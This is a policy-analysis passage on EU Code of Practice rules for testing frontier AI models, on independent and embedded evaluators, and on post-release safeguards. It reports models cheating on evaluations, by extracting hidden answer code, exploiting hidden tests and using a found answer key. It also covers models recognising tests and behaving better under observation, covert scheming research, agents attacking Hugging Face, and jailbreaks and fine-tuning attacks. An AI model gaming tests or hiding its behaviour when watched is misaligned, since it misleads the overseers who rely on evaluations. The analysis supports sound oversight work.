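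The evaluation team needs enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can fix faults. A software bug or an unnecessary refusal can make a dangerous model seem less capable than it is. The team should also have, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning (chain of thought) and data from inside the model.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods. That time has to cover designing or adapting the test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. Because this is an example, a company can justify a shorter period for a familiar test, and a new method may need longer.

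A launch date is a poor reason to shorten the testing period. Mougan and colleagues suggest that regulators who weigh the burden of a test should consider how far the company caused its own constraints. For example, a company that wants to launch a week after it finishes training has created its own shortage of time.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Even with ample time, it can be hard to get a clear answer from an uplift study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could have dangerous uses. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had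 only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers were off.

Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

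The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference was not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

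Other results point to a modest benefit. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models slightly reducing the chance of success and with models more than doubling it.

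The trial measured what these novices got out of the models, which may be much less than the models could have provided. The novices had four hours of training in using them, and 40% never uploaded an image. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have noticed. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Under the Code, a company could use such a trial as evidence about unskilled users, but the trial alone would not meet the elicitation standard.

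The models are also old by now. The last session took place in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, after the normal six-month deadline for reassessing a company's most capable models would have passed. A company cannot run a trial like this for every release, so it will have to combine older trials with faster tests of the new model and explain why the older results still apply.

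### When the model cheats

Agent tasks are faster, but their scores depend on the model solving the task as its designers intended. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time.

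METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it packed an exploit into an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate then depended on how METR counted such runs:

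| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of the three ways to treat runs in which a model cheated is clearly right. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

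METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but it rests only partly on METR's own test.

If a company follows the Code, how it scores cheating could determine its model's tier. The Code does not prescribe a rule for this, but the company must tell the AI Office how it scored each evaluation. The safest course would be to publish the result under every reasonable rule and use the least favourable one to set the tier. The cheating is also evidence about the model, because extracting hidden source code shows some skill at breaking into software and a tendency to ignore restrictions.

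### When the model recognises the test

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had cheated on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model recognised from the questions' unusual form that they came from a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it.

Test recognition is a wider problem than cheating, because a model that can spot a test might behave better during it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read such records and answered questions about whether they came from an evaluation or real use.

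The result is an AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest scored highest. Scores for Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures measure the ability to recognise tests, not how often models mention the possibility unprompted. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it unprompted in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers examined activity inside its models and found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of a test of destructive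 coding, and in under 1% of real conversations.

The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert misbehaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Training against deception reduced misbehaviour but also made the model more aware of its situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from the model recognising the test.

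Recognising a test is unlikely to affect every model in the same way. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, separates the question of whether a model recognises a test from whether it changes its safety-relevant behaviour. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer considers anything up to 10% acceptable. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is:

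5% − (−20%) = 25%

The model passes the test but is two and a half times over the limit in use. The −20 is an assumption for this example, and nobody has established a typical value.

More runs cannot correct this. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove it with two imaginary models, one that shows a behaviour in every test but never in use, and one that shows it half the time in both. The two models get the same score when tests and use are weighted equally. An ordinary benchmark reveals even less, because it includes no real use. Even the 3,000 clean runs in the table above put an upper limit only on how often the model misbehaves in tests.

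The Code counts it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms, and it requires companies to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise that risk. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose running the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and limiting the safety claim according to how differently the model performs. This seems the most practical approach for tasks such as coding, where developers have plenty of real examples to imitate. It works less well for something like a staged biological attack, which has no ordinary version. As models get better at spotting tests, developers will also find it harder to make the second version convincing.

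Later research that undermines the external validity of a company's tests can also be grounds for a new assessment.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A company can avoid some of this work if its new model is no more dangerous than an existing one. Appendix 2 of the Code sets out the comparison, which the company makes separately for each risk. It needs a "safe reference model" that meets three conditions:

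1. The model was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or it has been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

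The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it scores no higher than the comparison model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, the company foresees no materially different risk scenario, and no known difference between the two models would materially increase the risk. The company may disregard a negligible margin of error and minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk.

The company must still run its own tests on the model, but it does not have to use independent external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also does not have to update its Model Report every six months.

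The most obvious way to stretch this rule is to choose a benchmark that cannot distinguish the two models. If both solve 98% of an easy test, or none of a very hard one, their scores will match even if their abilities differ. Mougan and colleagues make the general point that such tests provide little information. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude the worst cases, but it lets the company choose them. The scores could also match if the new model recognises that it is being tested and underperforms.

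Another loophole is that a model released before July 2025 meets the first condition even if nobody has ever assessed it to the Code's standard. The third condition is then the only safeguard left, and a company that never looked closely at its old model may have no grounds for concern because it has no evidence.

A company could also chain comparisons, using each new model as the reference for the next. Suppose that Tern's successor solves 24% of the tasks instead of 22%, and the company dismisses the gain as minor. Once the company has completed the successor's own assessment, it can use the successor as the reference for a model that solves 26%. After ten such steps the score would be 42%, although no single comparison showed a material increase. The Code has no explicit rule that requires comparing the last model with the first.

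The AI Office has good arguments against such a chain. The company must justify each comparison in its Model Report and allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". Sampling error therefore counts against the company. If a 200-task test is accurate only to within about 6 points, a measured gain of 2 points could be a true gain of 8, and the company cannot call it negligible just because the test is imprecise. The AI Office can also use the reports to compare the tenth model with the first.

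### What "standardised protocols" means without a standard

Article 55 requires standardised protocols, but there is no official list of them. A harmonised standard could supply one, and would carry the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks. The presumption takes effect once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to the standard, under the rule reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*.

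The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, but it describes the current work as specific to high-risk AI systems. That work fell behind schedule. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They adopted one of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.

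MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying the launch of technical standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first. Even if the remaining high-risk standards arrive on time, developers of general-purpose models will still have no harmonised standard for evaluations.

The duty to use standardised protocols has nevertheless applied since August 2025, so the phrase must already have a meaning. The most sensible reading is a written procedure, fixed before the test begins, that another team could follow to get consistent results. This fits the Code's reproducibility requirement, for which the Code suggests public programming interfaces and existing technical standards and tools. Li and colleagues' pipeline, for example, accepts any evaluation written for Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the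 UK AI Security Institute. A shared format helps different teams run a test in the same way, but each company still chooses its own tests. Companies could agree on more in forums such as the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs to promote coherent application of the Code.

A formal standard might not be stricter than the companies' own protocols. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that industry's role in writing standards and providers' discretion could weaken the Act's constraints on AI agents.

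A standard that named particular tests would soon be out of date, and models would more easily recognise well-known tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp. A standard for the testing procedure would last longer. It could specify how many runs a test needs, what elicitation the company must report and how to score cheating, while leaving testers free to change the tasks.

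## Testing by independent evaluators

A company that designs, runs and scores its own tests may overlook its mistakes, and it has a financial interest in the result. Article 55 does not require outside testing, but the Code does. The Code's first draft called for independent expert testing by the AI Office and suitable third parties before release, The Decoder reported. The final version has separate requirements for companies to let outsiders test their models before and after release.

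### Before release

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code requires a company to have qualified independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. Similarly safe models are exempt. Otherwise, a company may go without external evaluators only if it fails to appoint qualified ones despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified.

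Evaluators qualify if they know the risk well, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see. The company must give them adequate access, information, time and computing power, by the same standards it applies to its own testers. It must not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without their permission. Otherwise it could learn what the evaluators ask and prepare its next model for those questions.

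If Tern's developer keeps a call for evaluators open for 20 business days and then gives those it chooses another 20 to test the model, the process will take eight weeks, plus time for contracts and security checks. A company that starts looking only a month before launch would therefore have difficulty claiming that it searched early.

If a company cannot find an independent evaluator, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the previous section, a model that solved 18% of Tern's tasks came to 29% with the safety margin, one point short of Tier 2. If the company added two points because no outsider had tested the model, the model would reach 31% and need the Tier 2 filters. But the Code does not specify how much to add, so the company could add half a point and avoid the filters.

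In its Model Report to the AI Office, the company must justify its choice of evaluators or the lack of them, describe the access and resources they received, and explain whether and how their input affected the decision to proceed. It must also include any available reports from them, subject to confidentiality. The evaluators can tell the AI Office directly what access they had, which makes it harder for a company to exaggerate what it gave them.

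### After release

Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model once it is on the market, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The evaluators must be able to test the version on the market that is most capable with respect to the risk in question and read its chains of thought. They must also get the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, which helps them measure what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards.

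The company can provide access through a programming interface, at its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model's parameters. It must publish its criteria for selecting applicants, and may set different criteria for access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not require the company to pay for the evaluators' work, so a university group would need its own funding.

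An evaluator who tries to make a model write malware may breach its terms of use, and the company could close the account or sue. The Code forbids legal or technical retaliation for testing or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

1. They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly allows it.
2. They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what they need, do not pass it on, and delete it as soon as they legally can.
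3. They do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Disclosure under agreed policies and timelines does not count as a threat.
5. They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure may not let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Suppose a university team finds a prompt that usually gets past Tern's filters. The company has six weeks to repair them. If it needs longer, it has a good argument for keeping the prompt secret, but a much weaker one for hiding that the filters fail.

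### What counts as independent

An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the company's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to support this independence.

The Code does not specify whether a fee creates financial dependence. A fee from one of many clients seems compatible with the definition, but a firm that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting it. METR avoids the problem by refusing payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers have given it access to their models and credit for using them. Such help should not disqualify an evaluator, since Appendix 3.5 requires companies to provide it.

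Evaluators who are free to reach their own conclusions may still not be free to publish them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The Code permits confidentiality agreements, so such a clause does not in itself breach it. A developer's right to approve the whole report would be harder to reconcile with independence, because the evaluator might soften its conclusions to get approval.

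### Outside tests in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025), it named its outside testers as the US and UK government AI safety institutes (the British one is now the AI Security Institute), METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early versions of its o3 model and final candidates for release. But METR had less time to test o3 than an earlier model, and expected that more effort to elicit the model's capabilities would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

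For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. These examples cover parts of three of the Code's four specified risks, but not the fourth, manipulation of the public. OpenAI does not present them as a complete list. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* added an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. METR also tested that model, as described in the previous section, and in September it published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

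METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own arguments about risk. In 2025, it received an unredacted sabotage report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interviewed key employees. For its March 2026 review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research and expected Anthropic to change the public version afterwards (METR, 2026).

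These reviews show how a company reached its decision, but they probably would not satisfy Appendix 3.5 on their own, because it requires outsiders to evaluate the model. A reviewer who relies on the company's test results can also repeat any mistakes in them.

The public learns about external tests mainly from system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings there "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides what readers see. Developers must give the AI Office more information in the Model Report, but the report's public summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and may omit how much time and access the evaluators had.

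### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late. A model can cause harm inside the company before release, and the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supports this argument. OpenAI's agents carried it out during development, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented it.

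Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made them the first step in his plan for slowing AI development, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match him.

The companies and evaluators then had to agree on who would control publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

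On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they get more information and can publish without approval. METR has the highest level, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

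OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives their tasks:

- Apollo Research looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and checks whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR carries out two assessments, of alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
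- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical support than to an independent check, although it will publish findings.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) outlines Apollo's arrangement, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes more of the terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) outlines METR's agreement with Anthropic.

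| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, with the same exceptions | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
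| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR may say publicly whether redactions were justified | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

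These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic has come much closer to what both companies promised.

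The Code requires neither arrangement. Appendix 3.5 does not entitle evaluators to work in the developer's offices or question its employees, so a signatory could end an embedded programme and still comply if other external evaluators tested its models properly.

### Too few evaluators

METR and Apollo Research appear often in this work, and METR now has people inside both companies. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents and would leave other things unreviewed.

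METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so money may not be its main constraint. But efforts to protect trade secrets could worsen the shortage of specialist evaluators. According to Reuters, the parties discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If every developer insisted on that, each would need its own team from a small pool.

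The Code makes an exception for companies that look for independent evaluators and fail to find any, so this shortage doesn't block a release. But the exception also gives companies a reason to offer terms that good evaluators will refuse. The AI Office can ask whom a company approached and on what terms, and it should be suspicious if evaluators who turned the company down work for its competitors.

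### Dependence on the company's goodwill

Evaluators who depend on a developer for access have a reason to avoid offending it, even if it does not pay them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, experienced this pressure when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They told Reuters that they stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

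Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought in early 2026, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control. Even so, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) avoided inviting obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. Those comparisons would have helped a regulator decide which company to examine first.

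The Code reduces this dependence by making external testing a commitment. A signatory that falls out with METR still has to find another qualified evaluator and explain the choice to the AI Office. But the ban on retaliation and the 30-day limit appear in Measure 3.5, which covers testing after release, and Appendix 3.5 does not repeat them for evaluators who test a model before release. Evaluators may also most fear not being invited back, which is hard to describe as "legal or technical retaliation".

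### The security risk of deep access

Each additional person with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. The Code lets the company keep the model on its own premises or hardware, and allows background checks on evaluators who could access the parameters. Evaluators must also have their own security protocols. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to access. According to Clubic, even METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the team embedded there.

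These precautions do not remove the risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The theft would have been far more serious if the key had been for a model version with few safeguards. This is a good reason to let evaluators use such a version only on the developer's systems, where the developer can cut off access at once.

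## Safeguards and monitoring after release

External evaluators may get a version of the model with few safeguards, but the public version has them all. Commitment 5 of the European Commission's Code requires these safeguards to be appropriate for the risk and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model. Adversarial pressure includes jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It also includes fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove its safeguards.

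A filter that blocks a request for ransomware in English but allows it in another language would probably fail this standard. The Code lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples but does not require any particular one. Some, such as techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, remain research goals for large language models. Companies rely mostly on data filtering, refusal training, input and output filters, and staged access.

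### Data filtering and refusal training

Data filtering removes material before the model can learn from it. A developer might leave out papers on making viruses more dangerous, so that the model can pass on less of that knowledge. Developers can also remove data that might teach the model unwanted behaviour. The Code gives the example of chains of thought that misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

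Filtering fails if the user supplies a paper that was removed from the training data, or if the model finds it online or works out its contents from general scientific knowledge. It also removes knowledge that honest researchers need. It is of limited use against cyberattacks because people who repair software flaws need much the same knowledge as people who exploit them.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It stops people who simply ask, but a skilled user can disguise the purpose of a request or split it into harmless-looking parts. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

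Part of that improvement may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that other models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were likely to do badly on them. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had not contributed to Astra's training data.

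A refusal rate of 91.5% is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five would work would be 1 − 0.915^5, or about 36%. OpenAI therefore runs a second test in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Both tests assess the model alone, without the filters used in the product.

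### Filters on requests and answers

The filters on a released model are usually classifiers, smaller AI models that check the user's request or the main model's answer and block anything they flag as harmful. They can still work after a jailbreak has gotten past the main model's own safeguards, because the attacker also has to get past a separate system. But harmful and harmless requests can look almost the same in biology, which makes them hard for a filter to tell apart. People who develop live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

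Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company restricted biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5. Its tests had shown that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, so Anthropic added a filter that redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

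Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, consulted experts, and retrained the filter on new examples. In August 2026, it reported that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which by August was Opus 5, so professional biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for much of their research.

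The 85% figure measures how much less often the filter interrupts people, not how many harmful requests the new filter misses. Anthropic says it verified that the filter still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no rate. The AI Office would need that rate to judge whether the change affected the risk.

If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter will flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a company receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. If its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The company can reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the harmful requests.

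The Code encourages precise safeguards that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting medical uses, and it recognises that such safeguards take more work. Anthropic's approach of starting with a broad filter and narrowing it later fits this guidance well, provided that the company measures what the narrower filter misses.

### When two filters fail together

Companies often use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. This helps less when the safeguards fail on the same requests.

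Suppose a company has one filter for requests, which misses 5% of harmful requests, and another for answers, which misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the second filter misses 10% of what gets past the first:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

But if the second filter misses everything that the first one misses, it adds no protection, and 5% get through. For 10,000 harmful requests, the results are:

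| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Harmful requests that get through | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 0.5% | 50 |
| 40% | 2% | 200 |
| 100% | 5% | 500 |

The filters miss 5% and 10% of harmful requests in all three rows, so a company can tell which row it is in only by testing the filters together. To be 95% confident that no more than 0.5% of harmful requests get through both, it would need to run about 600 harmful test requests with none getting through.

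Two filters are unlikely to fail independently if the company trained both on the same examples, since both may then be weak on the same rare languages or technical terms. Attackers make this worse by continually looking for wordings that defeat every layer. Once they find one, they can reuse and share it, and the average miss rates no longer describe their chances of getting through. For this reason, OpenAI prioritizes fixing jailbreaks that work for many different requests.

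Reusable jailbreaks also weaken one of OpenAI's arguments about biological risk. The company is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it expects someone building a weapon to need repeated help with many steps. That is reasonable for occasional failures, but a jailbreak that works every time would give the person help with every step.

Layers of safeguards are more likely to fail independently if they examine different things. A filter that checks each message separately may flag none of them, while a review of the whole account shows that the user has asked about every stage of an attack.

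### How much testing a safeguard needs

Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's decision to accept a risk depends on a safeguard, the more it must test that safeguard. If a model is too weak to help with an attack, its filters make little difference, so a light test may be enough. If a model would be too dangerous without its filters, the company must test them broadly and in depth, using state-of-the-art methods. It must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them or switched them off, and how likely they are to become less effective.

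Tern, the invented model from earlier sections, depends heavily on its filters. Without them, the company expects one major attack every ten years, and its limit is one every twenty. The filters therefore have to stop at least half of the criminal groups. If each group makes ten independent attempts, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds must satisfy:

1 − (1 − p)^10 ≤ 0.5, so p ≤ 0.067

The company's estimate of 4%, double the rate that specialists achieved in 200 attempts, is below 6.7%. But the estimate ignored sampling error. The true rate for the specialists could be as high as 5%, and doubling that gives 10%, which is too high. A larger test could settle the matter:

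| Successful attempts | Measured rate | Upper end of the 95% range | Doubled for skilful attackers | Below 6.7%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 2% | 10.6% | 21% | No |
| 4 of 200 | 2% | 5.0% | 10% | No |
| 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 3.1% | 6.2% | Yes |

All three tests measure the same rate, but only the largest one supports the release. This calculation is one way to show that the depth of a test matches the company's reliance on the result, though the Code does not prescribe it.

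In its Model Report, a company must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The AI Office can use the difference to see how much safety depends on the safeguards, and can ask for stronger evidence where the difference is large. The company must also describe the limits of its safeguards, such as the possibility that training a model on examples of bad behaviour will make future bad behaviour harder to spot.

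OpenAI scaled up tests of its safeguards and security controls in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. The public can see only part of the results, because the system card summarises an internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers.

### Staged access

With staged access, a company first gives a small group of vetted users access to a model or a dangerous ability. It can then admit more users if monitoring shows no serious problems, or cut off access if monitoring finds them.

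On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's cyber abilities had reached the Critical level of the company's Preparedness Framework. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, then took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release, which had more protections.

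OpenAI released Astra widely two days later but limited its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations. Everyone else gets a model with stricter limits, and accounts OpenAI considers high-risk get stricter limits still. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

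Anthropic also applies different safeguards for different users. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program offers verified biologists several Claude models with more permissive safeguards.

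Staged access keeps a dangerous ability away from most criminals, but a criminal who steals a trusted user's password gets that user's access. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model, along with trusted users who go beyond their approved uses. Developers therefore still need to monitor users who pass vetting. Outsiders can't judge the vetting unless they know who passed.

### When anyone can download the model

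A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these controls. The filters run on the company's servers, so people who run the model on their own computers can leave them out. They can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. If the company later finds that the model is too dangerous, withdrawing or recalling it under Measure 4.2 would achieve little, because the company can remove the official download but cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

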